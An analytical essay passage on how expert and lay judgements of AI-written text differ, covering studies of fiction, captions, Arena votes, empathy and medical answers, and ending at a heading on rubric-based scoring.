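Davis recalls an experiment from *Practical Criticism* (1929), in which the critic I. A. Richards gave his literature students 13 poems without the poets' names. Some praised verse by Alfred Noyes that George Orwell later called spurious bombast, and some dismissed poems by John Donne, D. H. Lawrence and Gerard Manley Hopkins. Donne's reputation was then at its height, and Orwell was sure that most of the students would have admired Donne's sonnet if they had seen his name. Expert opinion of a signed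 work may therefore partly reflect the writer's reputation, so a fair comparison of experts and lay readers has to hide the writers' names.

### Trained and general readers on the same prose

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed the same unsigned texts to trained and general readers. The trained readers were 28 writers from leading American MFA (Master of Fine Arts) programmes in creative writing. Most were still studying for the degree, so they were closer to promising young writers than to established critics. The general readers were 516 people with college degrees, recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies.

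The 28 writers also wrote the human texts, though nobody judged their own. For each text, a writer received 20 excerpts from one of 50 acclaimed authors, a description of the author's style and a summary of a real passage by that author. The writer then wrote up to 450 words with the same content in that style. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. Readers saw one human and one AI text and chose the better-written one. For a separate question about style, they also saw the author's real passage and chose the text that captured its style better.

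In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means readers favoured the AI texts. The fine-tuned models are copies of GPT-4o that the researchers trained further on one author's books. The percentages for these models come from the paper, and those for the prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios.

| Question and type of model | Trained readers: odds ratio | Trained readers: chose AI | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: chose AI |
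|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Style, prompted | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Quality, fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Style, fine-tuned | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

The odds ratios make the preferences look larger than they are. Each one divides the odds that readers pick an AI text by the odds that they pick a human text. Since readers must pick one of the two, this ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. If general readers choose the AI text 57.4% of the time, the odds are 1.35 to 1 for the AI text and 1 to 1.35 for the human text, which gives a ratio of 1.82. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained readers' preference for human prose as six- to eight-fold, but their figures imply that these readers chose the human text about 2.5 to 3 times as often as the AI text. That is still a strong preference, and on quality the general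 readers had the opposite one.

Trained readers also agreed with each other more on the quality of the prompted texts, with a kappa of 0.41, compared with 0.08 for general readers. If chance alone produces agreement half the time, these kappas correspond to two trained readers agreeing on about 70% of pairs and two general readers on about 54%.

A large group's verdict can be consistent even when agreement between individuals is low. Three trained readers and 19 general readers judged each pair. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how closely one panel's average would correlate with that of a similar panel. If we treat kappa as the correlation between two readers, the formula gives about 0.68 for panels of three trained readers and 0.62 for panels of 19 general readers. The general readers as a group were thus nearly as consistent as the expert panels, but they preferred different texts.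 A reward model trained on enough of the general readers' votes would therefore learn a real preference.

Experts and lay judges also gave different reasons for their preferences. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared the written explanations of the 28 writers with those of 131 lay judges. The lay judges often praised a text because it flowed well or was easier to follow, and called it moving or beautiful without saying how it achieved this. The writers' explanations averaged 126 words, compared with 79 for the lay judges, and more often pointed to particular lines, the narrator's point of view or an image. MFA programmes teach people to talk about writing in this way, so the longer explanations aren't necessarily better. But two experts judging the same pair often picked out the same strength or fault, and people who independently single out the same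 line are probably responding to something in the text.

A New York Times quiz produced a similar lay preference on a larger scale. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones. In *AI or Humans?* (2026), a blogger objects that Claude had selected the human passages, that not all of them were especially good, and that many readers of modern American poetry would recognise one of them. The quiz also had only five pairs, judging by the blogger's score of three out of five. A different choice of passages could therefore easily change the 54%, even though 86,000 readers are enough to make chance variation in the voting very small.

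### Training on an author's books

Chakrabarty and colleagues bought e-books of the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. For each author, they fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o to write the excerpts from their descriptions. They left the passages that the human writers had imitated out of the training data. Training and generation cost a median of $81 per author.

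This reversed the experts' preference. They now chose the AI text 58% of the time for quality and 74% for style, and general readers favoured it more than before. The experts' agreement on quality rose to a kappa of 0.67, so they weren't just guessing between texts they could no longer tell apart.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon, who counted the majority verdict on each pair, report that experts and lay judges ended up closer still. With prompted models, most experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of pairs and most lay judges in 44.0%, a gap of 38.7 percentage points. After fine-tuning, the gap was 6.7 points and no longer statistically significant. But 6.7 points is six of the 90 pairs, and the margin of error is about 14 points either way. The earlier paper, which had a larger lay sample, reports a statistically significant gap of 12 points between experts' and lay readers' individual choices.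 Both papers rely on the same 28 experts and the same number of pairs, so the second is not an independent replication. The gap on quality most likely shrank a great deal but did not close.

Experts may have liked the fine-tuned texts more because fine-tuning removed real faults. Experts were much less likely to choose a prompted text if an AI detector gave it a high score, and the density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of this effect. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for almost none of it, and the detector flagged 3% of the AI texts, down from 97%.

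Experts who know the habits of chatbots may also have recognised the prompted texts as AI writing, even without labels, and marked them down for that. Porter and Machery had found that people rate a poem lower when they believe AI wrote it. Both explanations predict that experts' objections will fade once the text no longer sounds like a chatbot. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by showing experts the same fine-tuned text under different labels. If experts rated it much lower when they thought AI had written it, some of their original preference for human prose was probably prejudice.

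The contest also suited the fine-tuned models. They had been trained to write passages from summaries, on data that was on average 583 times as long as the prompt with the 20 excerpts. The human writers were imitating someone else for $75 a text, which is not how they would normally do their best work. There were only 30 fine-tuned AI texts, each compared with three human ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that readers preferred the AI on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, but this count pools all the choices, seven out of eight of which came from general readers.

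### Do experts see something that lasts?

Defenders of expert judgement often argue, as Hume did, that good critics see past the first impressions that win over everyone else. One version of this claim is that experts respond to a depth that only a human writer can achieve. The reversal in the experts' preferences counts against this version, since they should otherwise have kept preferring the human texts.

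The reversal doesn't refute the more modest claim that experts are good judges of writing, because the fine-tuned texts may have been better. Experts also responded more strongly to fine-tuning than general readers did. The share of their quality judgements that favoured AI texts rose by 31 percentage points, compared with 13 points for general readers.

These writers may still have judged more hastily than their training would suggest. Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of them and showed them pairs in which they or another judge had preferred the AI text. Several said the discovery had shaken their confidence in their own taste. One admitted to "looking primarily for just readability" and worried about having chosen the easier text over the more unusual one. The writers had judged ten pairs at a time for a flat fee, which rewards quick reading, and an expert who hurries may favour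 ease of reading, which lay judges also praised.

None of these studies tested whether either group's preferences last. The readers judged short excerpts, and the researchers didn't ask them later which ones they remembered or wanted to read again. A direct test would have both groups choose between the texts, then reread them a few months later and choose again. If the general readers' second choices moved towards the experts' first ones, that would be good evidence that experts notice a text's qualities sooner than general readers do. If the experts moved towards the general readers instead, their training may have taught them to admire qualities that lose their appeal on rereading.

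### The argument that language models write kitsch

Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller try to explain in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) how people can enjoy AI writing and also find it hollow. Kitsch is work that looks like art but aims at mass appeal, such as an overly sentimental song. Using criteria from Tomas Kulka's *Kitsch and Art* (1996), they argue that the way developers train language models almost guarantees that the models will produce kitsch.

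Kitsch relies on stock emotions, which nearly everyone shares, such as love, nostalgia or delight in small children. Its effect comes mostly from its subject. An Eiffel Tower fridge magnet, for example, moves only people who have fond memories of Paris. Klinge and colleagues reason that stock emotions must appear more often in training text than any particular complicated emotion, so a model that learns to produce likely text will tend towards them. This is plausible, but they don't measure it.

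Kitsch is competent and conventional in form because its audience has to recognise the subject at once, and clumsy or experimental work would make that harder. A language model learns to predict the next word before any human rates its answers, which makes familiar phrasing likely and stylistic invention rare. Psychologists have also found that people tend to like what they can take in easily, so conventional work has an advantage with most audiences.

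The MFA studies complicate this premise, since a model trained on a single author's books wrote in that author's distinctive style well enough to win over experts. Klinge and colleagues could reply that kitsch, in their account, borrows stylistic innovations once other artists have established them, so even a perfect imitation of a Nobel laureate can be kitsch. But the human imitations in those studies would then be kitsch too, so the label would no longer distinguish human writing from machine writing.

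Klinge and colleagues then call RLHF "an engine for promoting outputs with mass appeal", because it rewards what people like. The link between reward models and Borda count, which favours broadly acceptable outputs, supports this claim. But RLHF promotes what appeals to the people who supply the ratings. If only poets rated poems, it would promote what appeals to poets, so this premise is about current practice and not the method itself.

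Klinge and colleagues also hold that a language model has no artistic intention and therefore nothing of its own to communicate. This premise makes the conclusion true almost by definition, because no text written by a model alone could count against it, however good readers found it. A person who uses a model as a tool can supply the intention, and Klinge and colleagues accept that such collaboration can produce good work.

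Whether kitsch is a fault in a story depends on what the story is meant to do. Easy reading and familiar feelings are part of the quality of a story meant for enjoyment, but they are only surface appeal in one meant to change how readers see its subject.

### Ten pairs of stories

Klinge and colleagues tested whether readers notice kitsch, using ten winning entries of about 500 words each from a competition for very short fiction. GPT-4o reduced each story to a one-sentence premise and then wrote a new story of the same length from the premise alone. In a pilot study, 60 readers judged which story in a pair was kitschier, and 50.7% of the votes went to the AI story. The readers' explanations showed that they used the word in several different ways.

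In the main study, 101 readers each chose one of four definitions of kitsch. For each of five pairs of stories, they then said which story was kitschier by that definition and which they had enjoyed more. The last two columns of the table show the estimated chance that a reader enjoyed the AI story more, depending on which story they had called kitschier.

| Definition of kitsch | Readers | Called the AI story kitschier | Enjoyed AI more, if the human story was kitschier | Enjoyed AI more, if the AI story was kitschier |
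|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentimental or manipulative | 35 | 85.1% | 50.0% | 63.8% |
| Easy and instantly accessible | 17 | 70.6% | 52.0% | 80.0% |
| Badly written or in bad taste | 22 | 31.8% | 90.7% | 28.6% |
| Quirky, ironic or for a niche taste | 27 | 42.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Readers who took kitsch to mean sentimentality or easy reading, the two senses closest to Kulka's, usually found it in the AI story, while those who took it to mean bad writing usually found it in the prize-winning human story. Overall, the AI story received 59.5% of the votes for kitschier story, but that share depends on how many readers chose each definition. The same problem could arise in any study where people rate "creativity" or "depth" without being given a definition.

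Enjoyment depended much less on how readers defined kitsch. Readers enjoyed the AI story more in 67% of pairs, with no significant difference between the definition groups. Even readers who had just called the AI story sentimental usually enjoyed it more than the human one. Klinge and colleagues suggest that people may like these stories because they are kitschy. This fits the results for readers who defined kitsch as easy reading, but there were only 17 of them, and people may also call a story easy because they enjoyed it.

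The study's method may have produced some of the kitsch. In one original story, a man called Tom drinks on a park bench and later, drunk in a children's playground, screams a girl's name. GPT-4o turned this into a premise about a parent's "heartbreaking guilt and despair over a tragic loss". Its new story has a clutched toy lion, a dead little girl with golden curls and a father who resolves to honour her memory. The premise had already replaced the original details with stock emotion, so a human writer starting from it might also have turned sentimental. Asking some human writers to try would show how much of the difference comes from the model. The study also used only ten pairs of English stories and one model, and ideas of kitsch differ between countries.

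### Cartoon captions

The New Yorker's cartoon caption contest offers another way to compare experts with a crowd. Readers submit captions for a cartoon, the editors pick three finalists from thousands of entries, and readers vote for the winner. Visitors to the contest's website also rate individual entries as unfunny, somewhat funny or funny, so the editors and the crowd judge the same pool of entries.

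In such a large pool, the editors and the crowd can choose different winners even if they mostly agree. Suppose there are 5,000 entries and the editors' opinions of the captions correlate at 0.8 with the crowd scores, much higher than the agreement between two readers in the MFA studies. If both are normally distributed, the crowd's favourite would typically come about ninth on the editors' list and miss the final, even though both groups would consider it one of the best captions of the week. A developer who compares only the winners would therefore overestimate how much the two groups' senses of humour differ.

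The editors also have to choose three captions, while the crowd scores each caption separately. If the ten highest-scoring captions all make the same pun, an editor who wants three different jokes will use only one of them. Leaving out the other nine would look like disagreement about what is funny, when in fact the editor wanted variety, which scores for individual captions can't reflect. For a fair comparison, the editors would have to rate a random sample of entries one by one, without seeing the crowd's scores.

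### How much readers with the same training differ

Experts' agreement in the MFA studies was moderate at best on the prompted texts, so treating "the expert view" as a single standard hides real differences. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, model each reader separately. They combined five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and swings in emotion. They start from the idea that reader $j$ values story $i$ as a weighted sum of its features:

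$$U_j(x_i) = \sum_{f} w_{jf}\, x_{if}$$

Here $x_{if}$ is the amount of feature $f$ in the story and $w_{jf}$ is how much the reader cares about it. In practice, Marco and colleagues used a more flexible statistical model to predict which of two stories each reader would prefer, and recorded how heavily the prediction relied on each feature. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly lay readers, gave most weight to readability and rich language. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes, variety of expression and the emotional course of the story. The grouping method did not use information about who was an expert, so some readers could end up in the group that their training wouldn't predict.

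However, no dataset in the collection includes both critics and lay readers. Business students and online workers rated some of the stories, literature students rated others, and 13 critics and writers rated the rest, using different scales and criteria. The two groups may therefore partly reflect the stories and instructions people received. The weights also show how much a feature mattered to a reader but not whether the reader liked it, so someone who loves long sentences and someone who hates them can have the same profile.

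Experts might agree more when asked narrower questions. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, collected 8,618 judgements of individual phrases from 26 professional writers. The writers read passages closely and said whether each phrase made sense alone, whether it fitted the context and whether it was original. Agreement looks high, at 0.78 for originality and 0.72 for fitting the context.

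These figures come from a version of kappa that assumes chance agreement of one half, and are not comparable with the 0.41 above. The writers called a phrase original only 7% of the time. Two people who each marked 7% of phrases at random would agree on 87% of them, nearly always because neither had marked the phrase, and would score 0.74 on this scale. At least one writer called 589 of the 2,783 phrases (21%) original, which is close to what three people marking at random would produce. The writers therefore agreed that most phrases are ordinary, but the study provides little evidence that they agreed on which ones are original.

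On average, they still judged AI text less creative than human text. The odds that they judged a phrase creative (original, sensible and fitting) were about half as high for GPT-5 or Claude 4.1 as for stories in The New Yorker. Each model wrote only five passages, and the confidence intervals for the odds ratios run from about 0.3 to 0.94. Raters can share an average tendency and still disagree widely about single phrases, just as the general readers in the MFA study leaned towards AI texts but agreed on few particular pairs.

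### Error and taste

Readers sometimes disagree because one of them is mistaken and sometimes because their tastes differ, and the same remark can reflect either. One lay judge in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for very long sentences. The complaint would be an error if the question were which text is closer to Wallace's style, and seeing his real passage should correct it. If the question were which text is better written, the complaint can be a matter of taste that more information would not change.

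Researchers can often tell missing information from a difference in taste by giving readers more information or more time. If someone dislikes a poem by Eliot because it "doesn't make sense" and changes their mind after reading a short note on it, the original rating came partly from missing information. If they understand the note and still prefer ChatGPT's poem, they have a different taste. Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again a few weeks later would also help separate noise, where readers contradict their own earlier choices, from taste, where they repeat their choices but disagree with each other. Kappa can't distinguish noise from taste, and none of the studies described here repeated its judgements. The low agreement among general readers might therefore come from careless reading, varied tastes or both.

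Developers can reduce error with better instructions, more time or raters who know the subject, but for differences in taste they have to decide whose preferences to serve. In a standard reward model, each group's influence depends on how many votes it supplies. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' comparison of human texts with prompted AI ones, the AI texts get about 53% of the pooled votes on quality, because each pair had 19 general readers and only three experts. If each group counted equally, their share would be about 42%. The choice of weighting would therefore affect whether a model trained on these votes learned to write more like a chatbot or more like the MFA students.

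## Expert and lay judgements of professional work

Disagreement about a story can be a matter of taste, but a diagnosis or a drug dose can be wrong regardless of what the reader thinks. Lay votes can substitute for expert judgement of such answers if lay raters notice the errors, or if the errors they miss are spread evenly enough that the better answer or model still wins.

### Arena voters and fact-checkers

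The best evidence for trusting crowd votes comes from Chiang and colleagues, who had experts rejudge a random sample of 160 Arena contests. Each contest paired GPT-4-Turbo with either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts didn't know which model had written which answer, and they took three to five minutes per contest to check the facts with tools such as a search engine. Arena voters agreed with the experts in 73 to 83% of contests, and the two experts agreed with each other in 79 to 90%.

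Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. They attribute most of the disagreement between the experts to prompts that have no single right answer. Voters disagreed with the experts more often than the experts disagreed with each other, by an estimated 5 to 10 percentage points, and they attribute most of this gap to voters' mistakes, such as overlooking factual errors.

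Every judge chose GPT-4-Turbo most of the time, so much of the agreement between them could be due to chance. The last column of the table shows the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge chose GPT-4-Turbo and assuming no ties.

| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Judges | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and first expert | 72.8% | 75% |
| | Voters and second expert | 77.8% | 73% |
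| | The two experts | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and first expert | 73.8% | 67% |
| | Voters and second expert | 83.1% | 71% |
| | The two experts | 79.4% | 76% |

In the first row, voters and the expert agreed no more often than chance would predict. Ties would lower the chance figures, so agreement relative to chance may be better than it appears. Even so, the study gives only weak and uneven evidence that a single vote would match a fact-checker's choice.

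The votes were better for comparing models, which is what Arena uses them for. Voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B 81% of the time, and the experts did 89% and 87% of the time. Voters preferred it to GPT-3.5-Turbo 76% of the time, compared with 83% and 89% for the experts. The voters put the models in the right order but made the gap too small, as if roughly a fifth to a quarter of their votes had been random. For closely matched models, a site could make up for that much noise by collecting 1.5 to 1.9 times as many votes.

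More votes help only if the crowd's mistakes are random, and this sample was an easy test. The models date from 2023, and one of each pair was much weaker, so it probably made many errors that anyone could see. Voters who compare two strong models have to find subtler errors. The experts were also graduate students at Berkeley who weren't necessarily trained in the subjects of the prompts. Their main advantage was that they looked things up, so the study is better evidence for the value of checking than of expertise.

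### Who can judge empathy?

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts and a larger group of crowdworkers rate 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another person, not an AI system, tries to offer support. The raters answered 21 questions from four frameworks for judging empathy, including how far the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions.

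Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large gaps between ratings more heavily than small ones. Across the 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. (The second figure is the median of the values in their full table, but their discussion gives it as 0.20.) The crowd gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

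One supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. Of four crowdworkers, one thought it validated the person's emotions, another thought it encouraged them to say more, a third thought it showed understanding, and only the fourth agreed with the experts. In 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding.

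Kumar and colleagues suggest several reasons. Crowdworkers don't know the theory behind the questions and may give a supporter credit for meaning well, whereas the experts judge the words. Most people also write only moderately empathic messages themselves, so they may not recognise better ones. The crowdworkers may also have made less effort. An hour of training didn't bring one group of them up to the experts' level. Averaging several crowdworkers' ratings didn't either, as we would expect if they share a generous bias.

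However, the experts' standard isn't the only reasonable one. Several questions ask whether a reply would make the recipient feel, for instance, understood or cared for, and the recipient is the best judge of that. In the one dataset where recipients rated the replies, the crowd came closer to their ratings than the experts did on six of nine questions. The median kappa with recipients was 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts.

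Kumar and colleagues warn that recipients and crowdworkers may both have inflated their scores out of politeness, so the two groups' scores could be similar even if the crowdworkers had no real insight. Comparing how each group ranked the replies, instead of how high it scored them, would help settle this. Until then, the experts seem to be the better judges of whether a message follows the principles of empathic communication, but not necessarily of whether it comforted the recipient.

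### Can patients spot a wrong medical answer?

Medical advice is a harder test, because patients usually can't check an answer and a wrong one can hurt them. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, showed 300 lay people doctors' answers from an online platform and a language model's answers, which physicians had labelled as high or low in accuracy. In the published version, *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, participants rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors'. The ratings therefore seem to contain some information about accuracy, but they would barely help anyone choose between a doctor's answer and an inaccurate one from the model.

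*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions using an AI tool that explained its diagnoses in plain language. The explanations raised lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If both figures are percentage points from the same baseline, the explanations help lay people on average only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice, but medical students were more easily misled than experienced doctors.

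No one rated the answers in this experiment, but people who adopt a wrong diagnosis because the explanation sounds reasonable are unlikely to give that explanation a low rating.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, had five physicians and ten lay people rate the same answers from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions were 30 posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical advice, and the raters didn't know which model wrote each answer. The physicians clearly separated the models, scoring GPT-5 highest on accuracy, completeness and conveying the right urgency, and lowest on potential harm. The lay raters gave all three models similarly favourable scores, so a developer with only their ratings would have had little reason to choose one model over another.

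Part of this contrast comes from the different questions the two groups answered. The physicians rated medical qualities, while the lay raters judged whether an answer was easy to understand, trustworthy and something they could act on. Three models can differ in accuracy and still be equally easy to read. Afolabi and colleagues also limited Claude's answers to 300 tokens, which may have lowered its scores for completeness. The physicians flagged almost no invented facts, so the lay raters had few gross errors to miss.

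The GPT-5 answers that the physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. This pattern is tentative because it is based on 30 questions, but if it holds, selecting the answers that patients find clearest would tend to discard the better medical advice. More encouragingly, lay people trusted Gemini's answers more when they were more accurate.

### When patients are the harsher judges

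Lay raters aren't always too generous. For *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,257 written consultations between Chinese cancer doctors and their patients and had GPT-4 answer the same questions. Three oncologists and 20 people in treatment for cancer judged both sets of answers. The table shows the results for questions about treatment decisions and for requests to explain a symptom or a test result.

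| Judgement | Treatment: doctors | Treatment: GPT-4 | Explanation: doctors | Explanation: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate, according to oncologists | 98.0% | 96.9% | 95.1% | 92.4% |
| At least moderately trustworthy, according to patients | 93.3% | 50.7% | 77.5% | 77.6% |

The patients' trust didn't match the oncologists' judgements of accuracy. Patients trusted GPT-4 far less than they trusted the doctors on treatment decisions, where the oncologists judged it only about one point less accurate. They trusted the two equally on explanations, where the accuracy gap was nearly three points. Bai and colleagues report a significant difference in accuracy only for treatment decisions, but by their own counts the gap was larger and clearer for explanations.

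The two groups also disagreed about empathy. On treatment decisions, the oncologists gave high scores to GPT-4 more often than to the doctors, while the patients gave GPT-4 a median of 2 out of 5 and the doctors a median of 4. Oncologists may credit a chatbot for sympathetic sentences that patients have come to find hollow. The researchers removed the chatbot's disclaimers but changed nothing else, so the patients may also have recognised its style and therefore distrusted it.

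These patients had more experience of the illness than an ordinary crowd, but they were judging answers to other people's questions, and each was assigned about 425 consultations without pay. Their ratings are good evidence that lay people and specialists can reach opposite conclusions about the same text, but they don't show how the people who asked the questions would have felt about the answers.

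Patients' expectations of doctors also affect which chatbot they prefer. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) asked people in urban India to choose between two fictional chatbots, Verity and Max, and 54% preferred Max. Among participants with more education, 64% preferred Verity, compared with 28% of those with less. Some found Verity too passive, because they didn't count advice to rest as treatment and saw a prescription as a sign of care. A chatbot trained on such votes could learn to recommend drugs that people don't need, and what it learned would depend on the voters' education.

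### The limits of experts

Experts' time is scarce. Bai and colleagues invited 60 oncologists to contribute consultations, and 17 took part. Fact-checking the 240,000 votes that Arena had collected by January 2024, at three to five minutes each, would have taken 12,000 to 20,000 hours, or six to ten years of full-time work for one person.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Other professionals from the same occupation compare the model's deliverable, such as a legal brief or a slide deck, with one by a human expert, without knowing which is which. Two graders agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the human ones 66% of the time. The professionals agreed with each other about as often as the contractors who compared answers for InstructGPT, although the tasks were very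 different.

Blind comparison by professionals doesn't remove the influence of surface appeal either. OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on the look of documents and slides, and GPT-5 on accuracy. A clear layout is part of the job in client work, but a grader who chooses one winner has to weigh layout against mistakes in the figures.

Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, found a similar preference for polished writing among 20 specialists in language processing. The specialists rated passages from papers in their own field as clearer and more exciting after GPT-3.5 had revised them, even though many expressed negative attitudes towards such tools. The revisions may really have been clearer, so this doesn't prove bias, but it does show that specialists respond to style as well as content.

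The choice of expert can change the result. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye doctors compared answers by AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, with answers by the doctors who had written up the cases. Consultants, the most senior group, preferred AMIE's answer 36% of the time, compared with 55% for fellows and 67% for residents, who are still in training. The consultants may have noticed faults that the residents missed, or they may have preferred the way their own colleagues write, and the votes alone can't show which. The two clinicians in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) applied different standards to the same AI answers. Where a panel of AI judges was split, the stricter clinician approved at most a third of the answers and the more lenient one between half and two thirds.

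Raters with different levels of expertise can also agree on which answer is better but disagree about what is wrong with the other. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about medicines. Each preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time. But the beginner found factual errors in 46% of ChatGPT's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. A developer could reliably identify the better source from their preferences, but would get a different account of what to fix from each evaluator.

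### Judgements that shift

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked experts to judge the same business proposals twice, a check that none of the writing studies made. Nine experts from language-processing research and the IT industry first scored the proposals on qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. When experts rescored some of them about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, while another 37.5% were one point higher and 25% were one point lower.

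All three percentages are multiples of 12.5%, so they could come from as few as eight scores. No score moved by more than a point, which suggests the experts' general view of a proposal was fairly stable even if the exact score wasn't. Lay judgements shift too. Chen and colleagues found that Arena voters became harsher towards models that hadn't changed. Lin and colleagues had no lay raters, so their result doesn't show that experts are less consistent than anyone else.

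Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to describe their criteria, and gave these descriptions to a language model that was learning to predict each expert's scores. For seven of the nine experts, the model predicted less accurately with the criteria than with only the expert's professional background. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can't put all of their judgement into words. But the experts wrote the descriptions after scoring, and the model was small and may have used the extra text badly.

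Lin and colleagues argue that disagreement between experts often reflects legitimate differences in professional judgement, so a single correct standard may not exist. This is plausible for innovativeness or market size, where experts weigh uncertain evidence differently. It doesn't explain why one expert scores the same proposal differently three months later, and some of that variation is noise.

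### The founders' case for lay judges

In *Gaming the Arena*, a study of the site Arena, Hind (2025), a researcher at the University of Manchester, argues that such arenas thrive on a desire to capture attention. Arena's co-founders have defended their reliance on the public. According to ZDNet Korea's report on the paper, Ion Stoica said that the team had asked experts to evaluate models, but nearly all had declined for lack of time. Anastasios Angelopoulos said that the world is turning against the idea of experts as the final judges of everything, and that people without a doctorate can have valuable opinions.

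Stoica's argument is a good reason not to ask experts to judge every contest, but a site could still ask them to check a sample. Checking 1% of those 240,000 votes would have taken 120 to 200 hours. Comparing the public's votes with the judgements of experts in the relevant fields would show on which subjects the two groups agree. The site could then rely on votes for those subjects and pay for expert judgement on the rest.

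Angelopoulos is right about opinions on whether an answer suited the person who asked. Users know what they were trying to find out, how much they already understood, and whether the answer was clear enough to act on. The home baker knows that she has only an hour and no kitchen scales, which a professional baker reading her question would have to guess. Her vote is first-hand evidence on such matters, but many of the lay raters in these studies were judging answers to somebody else's question.

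Her vote is much weaker evidence on whether the dough needs a longer rise. She could find out by baking another loaf, but a patient who receives a wrong diagnosis may not find out until it has done harm. Respect for people's opinions is no reason to rely on the patient's judgement here, because the patient wants to get better, and a wrong answer doesn't serve that aim, however convincing it is. The Indian participants who wanted a prescription were entitled to want a doctor who takes them seriously, but we can't tell from their preference whether the drug would help them.

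A single vote mixes the two kinds of judgement, so developers would learn more from separate questions. But a separate question about accuracy doesn't help if the raters don't check the facts, as in Wu and Aji's experiment. Lay readers can reliably report whether an answer was easy to follow, but they may only be guessing when asked whether it is trustworthy or answered the question.

The order of selection also matters when a wrong answer could do harm. Experts could first reject answers that contain serious errors, and users could then choose among the rest for clarity and fit. An answer with a wrong dose would then be rejected however pleasant its style, and patients wouldn't have to accept an answer they don't understand because an expert liked its technical detail. If users chose first, they might keep only the clearest answers and discard the most accurate ones before the experts saw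 them.

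## Written expert criteria compared with votes

Experts don't have time to check every answer, but they can write a list, called a rubric, of what a good answer to a question should contain. A person or a program can then score any number of answers against the same rubric. A rubric's standard is explicit, unlike a vote's, but it covers only the qualities its writers thought to include.

### Scoring an answer against a rubric

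A professional baker might write four criteria for the home baker's question and give each a weight. A negative weight marks something an answer should avoid.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives too short a rise as the most likely cause | +5 | Yes | No |
| Explains how to check the dough | +3 | Yes | No |
| Mentions at least one other possible cause | +2 | No | Yes |
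| Makes a false claim about baking | −4 | No | Yes |

If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the criterion holds for an answer and 0 when it doesn't, a common formula for the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Answer A earns eight points for the first two criteria and four for making no false claim, for a total of 12 out of 14, or 0.86. Answer B earns two out of 14, or 0.14. Its praise and bold headings earn nothing because no criterion mentions them.

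The score still depends on how strictly the grader reads the criteria. If B's list of ten causes includes too short a rise, a lenient grader might also give credit for the first criterion, which would increase B's score to 0.50.

A weighted sum also lets several small merits make up for one serious fault. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. With the weights used in training, an answer that met all seven criteria except the one for the recommended dose would score 81%. A developer could prevent this by capping the score of any answer that fails an essential criterion.

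### HealthBench

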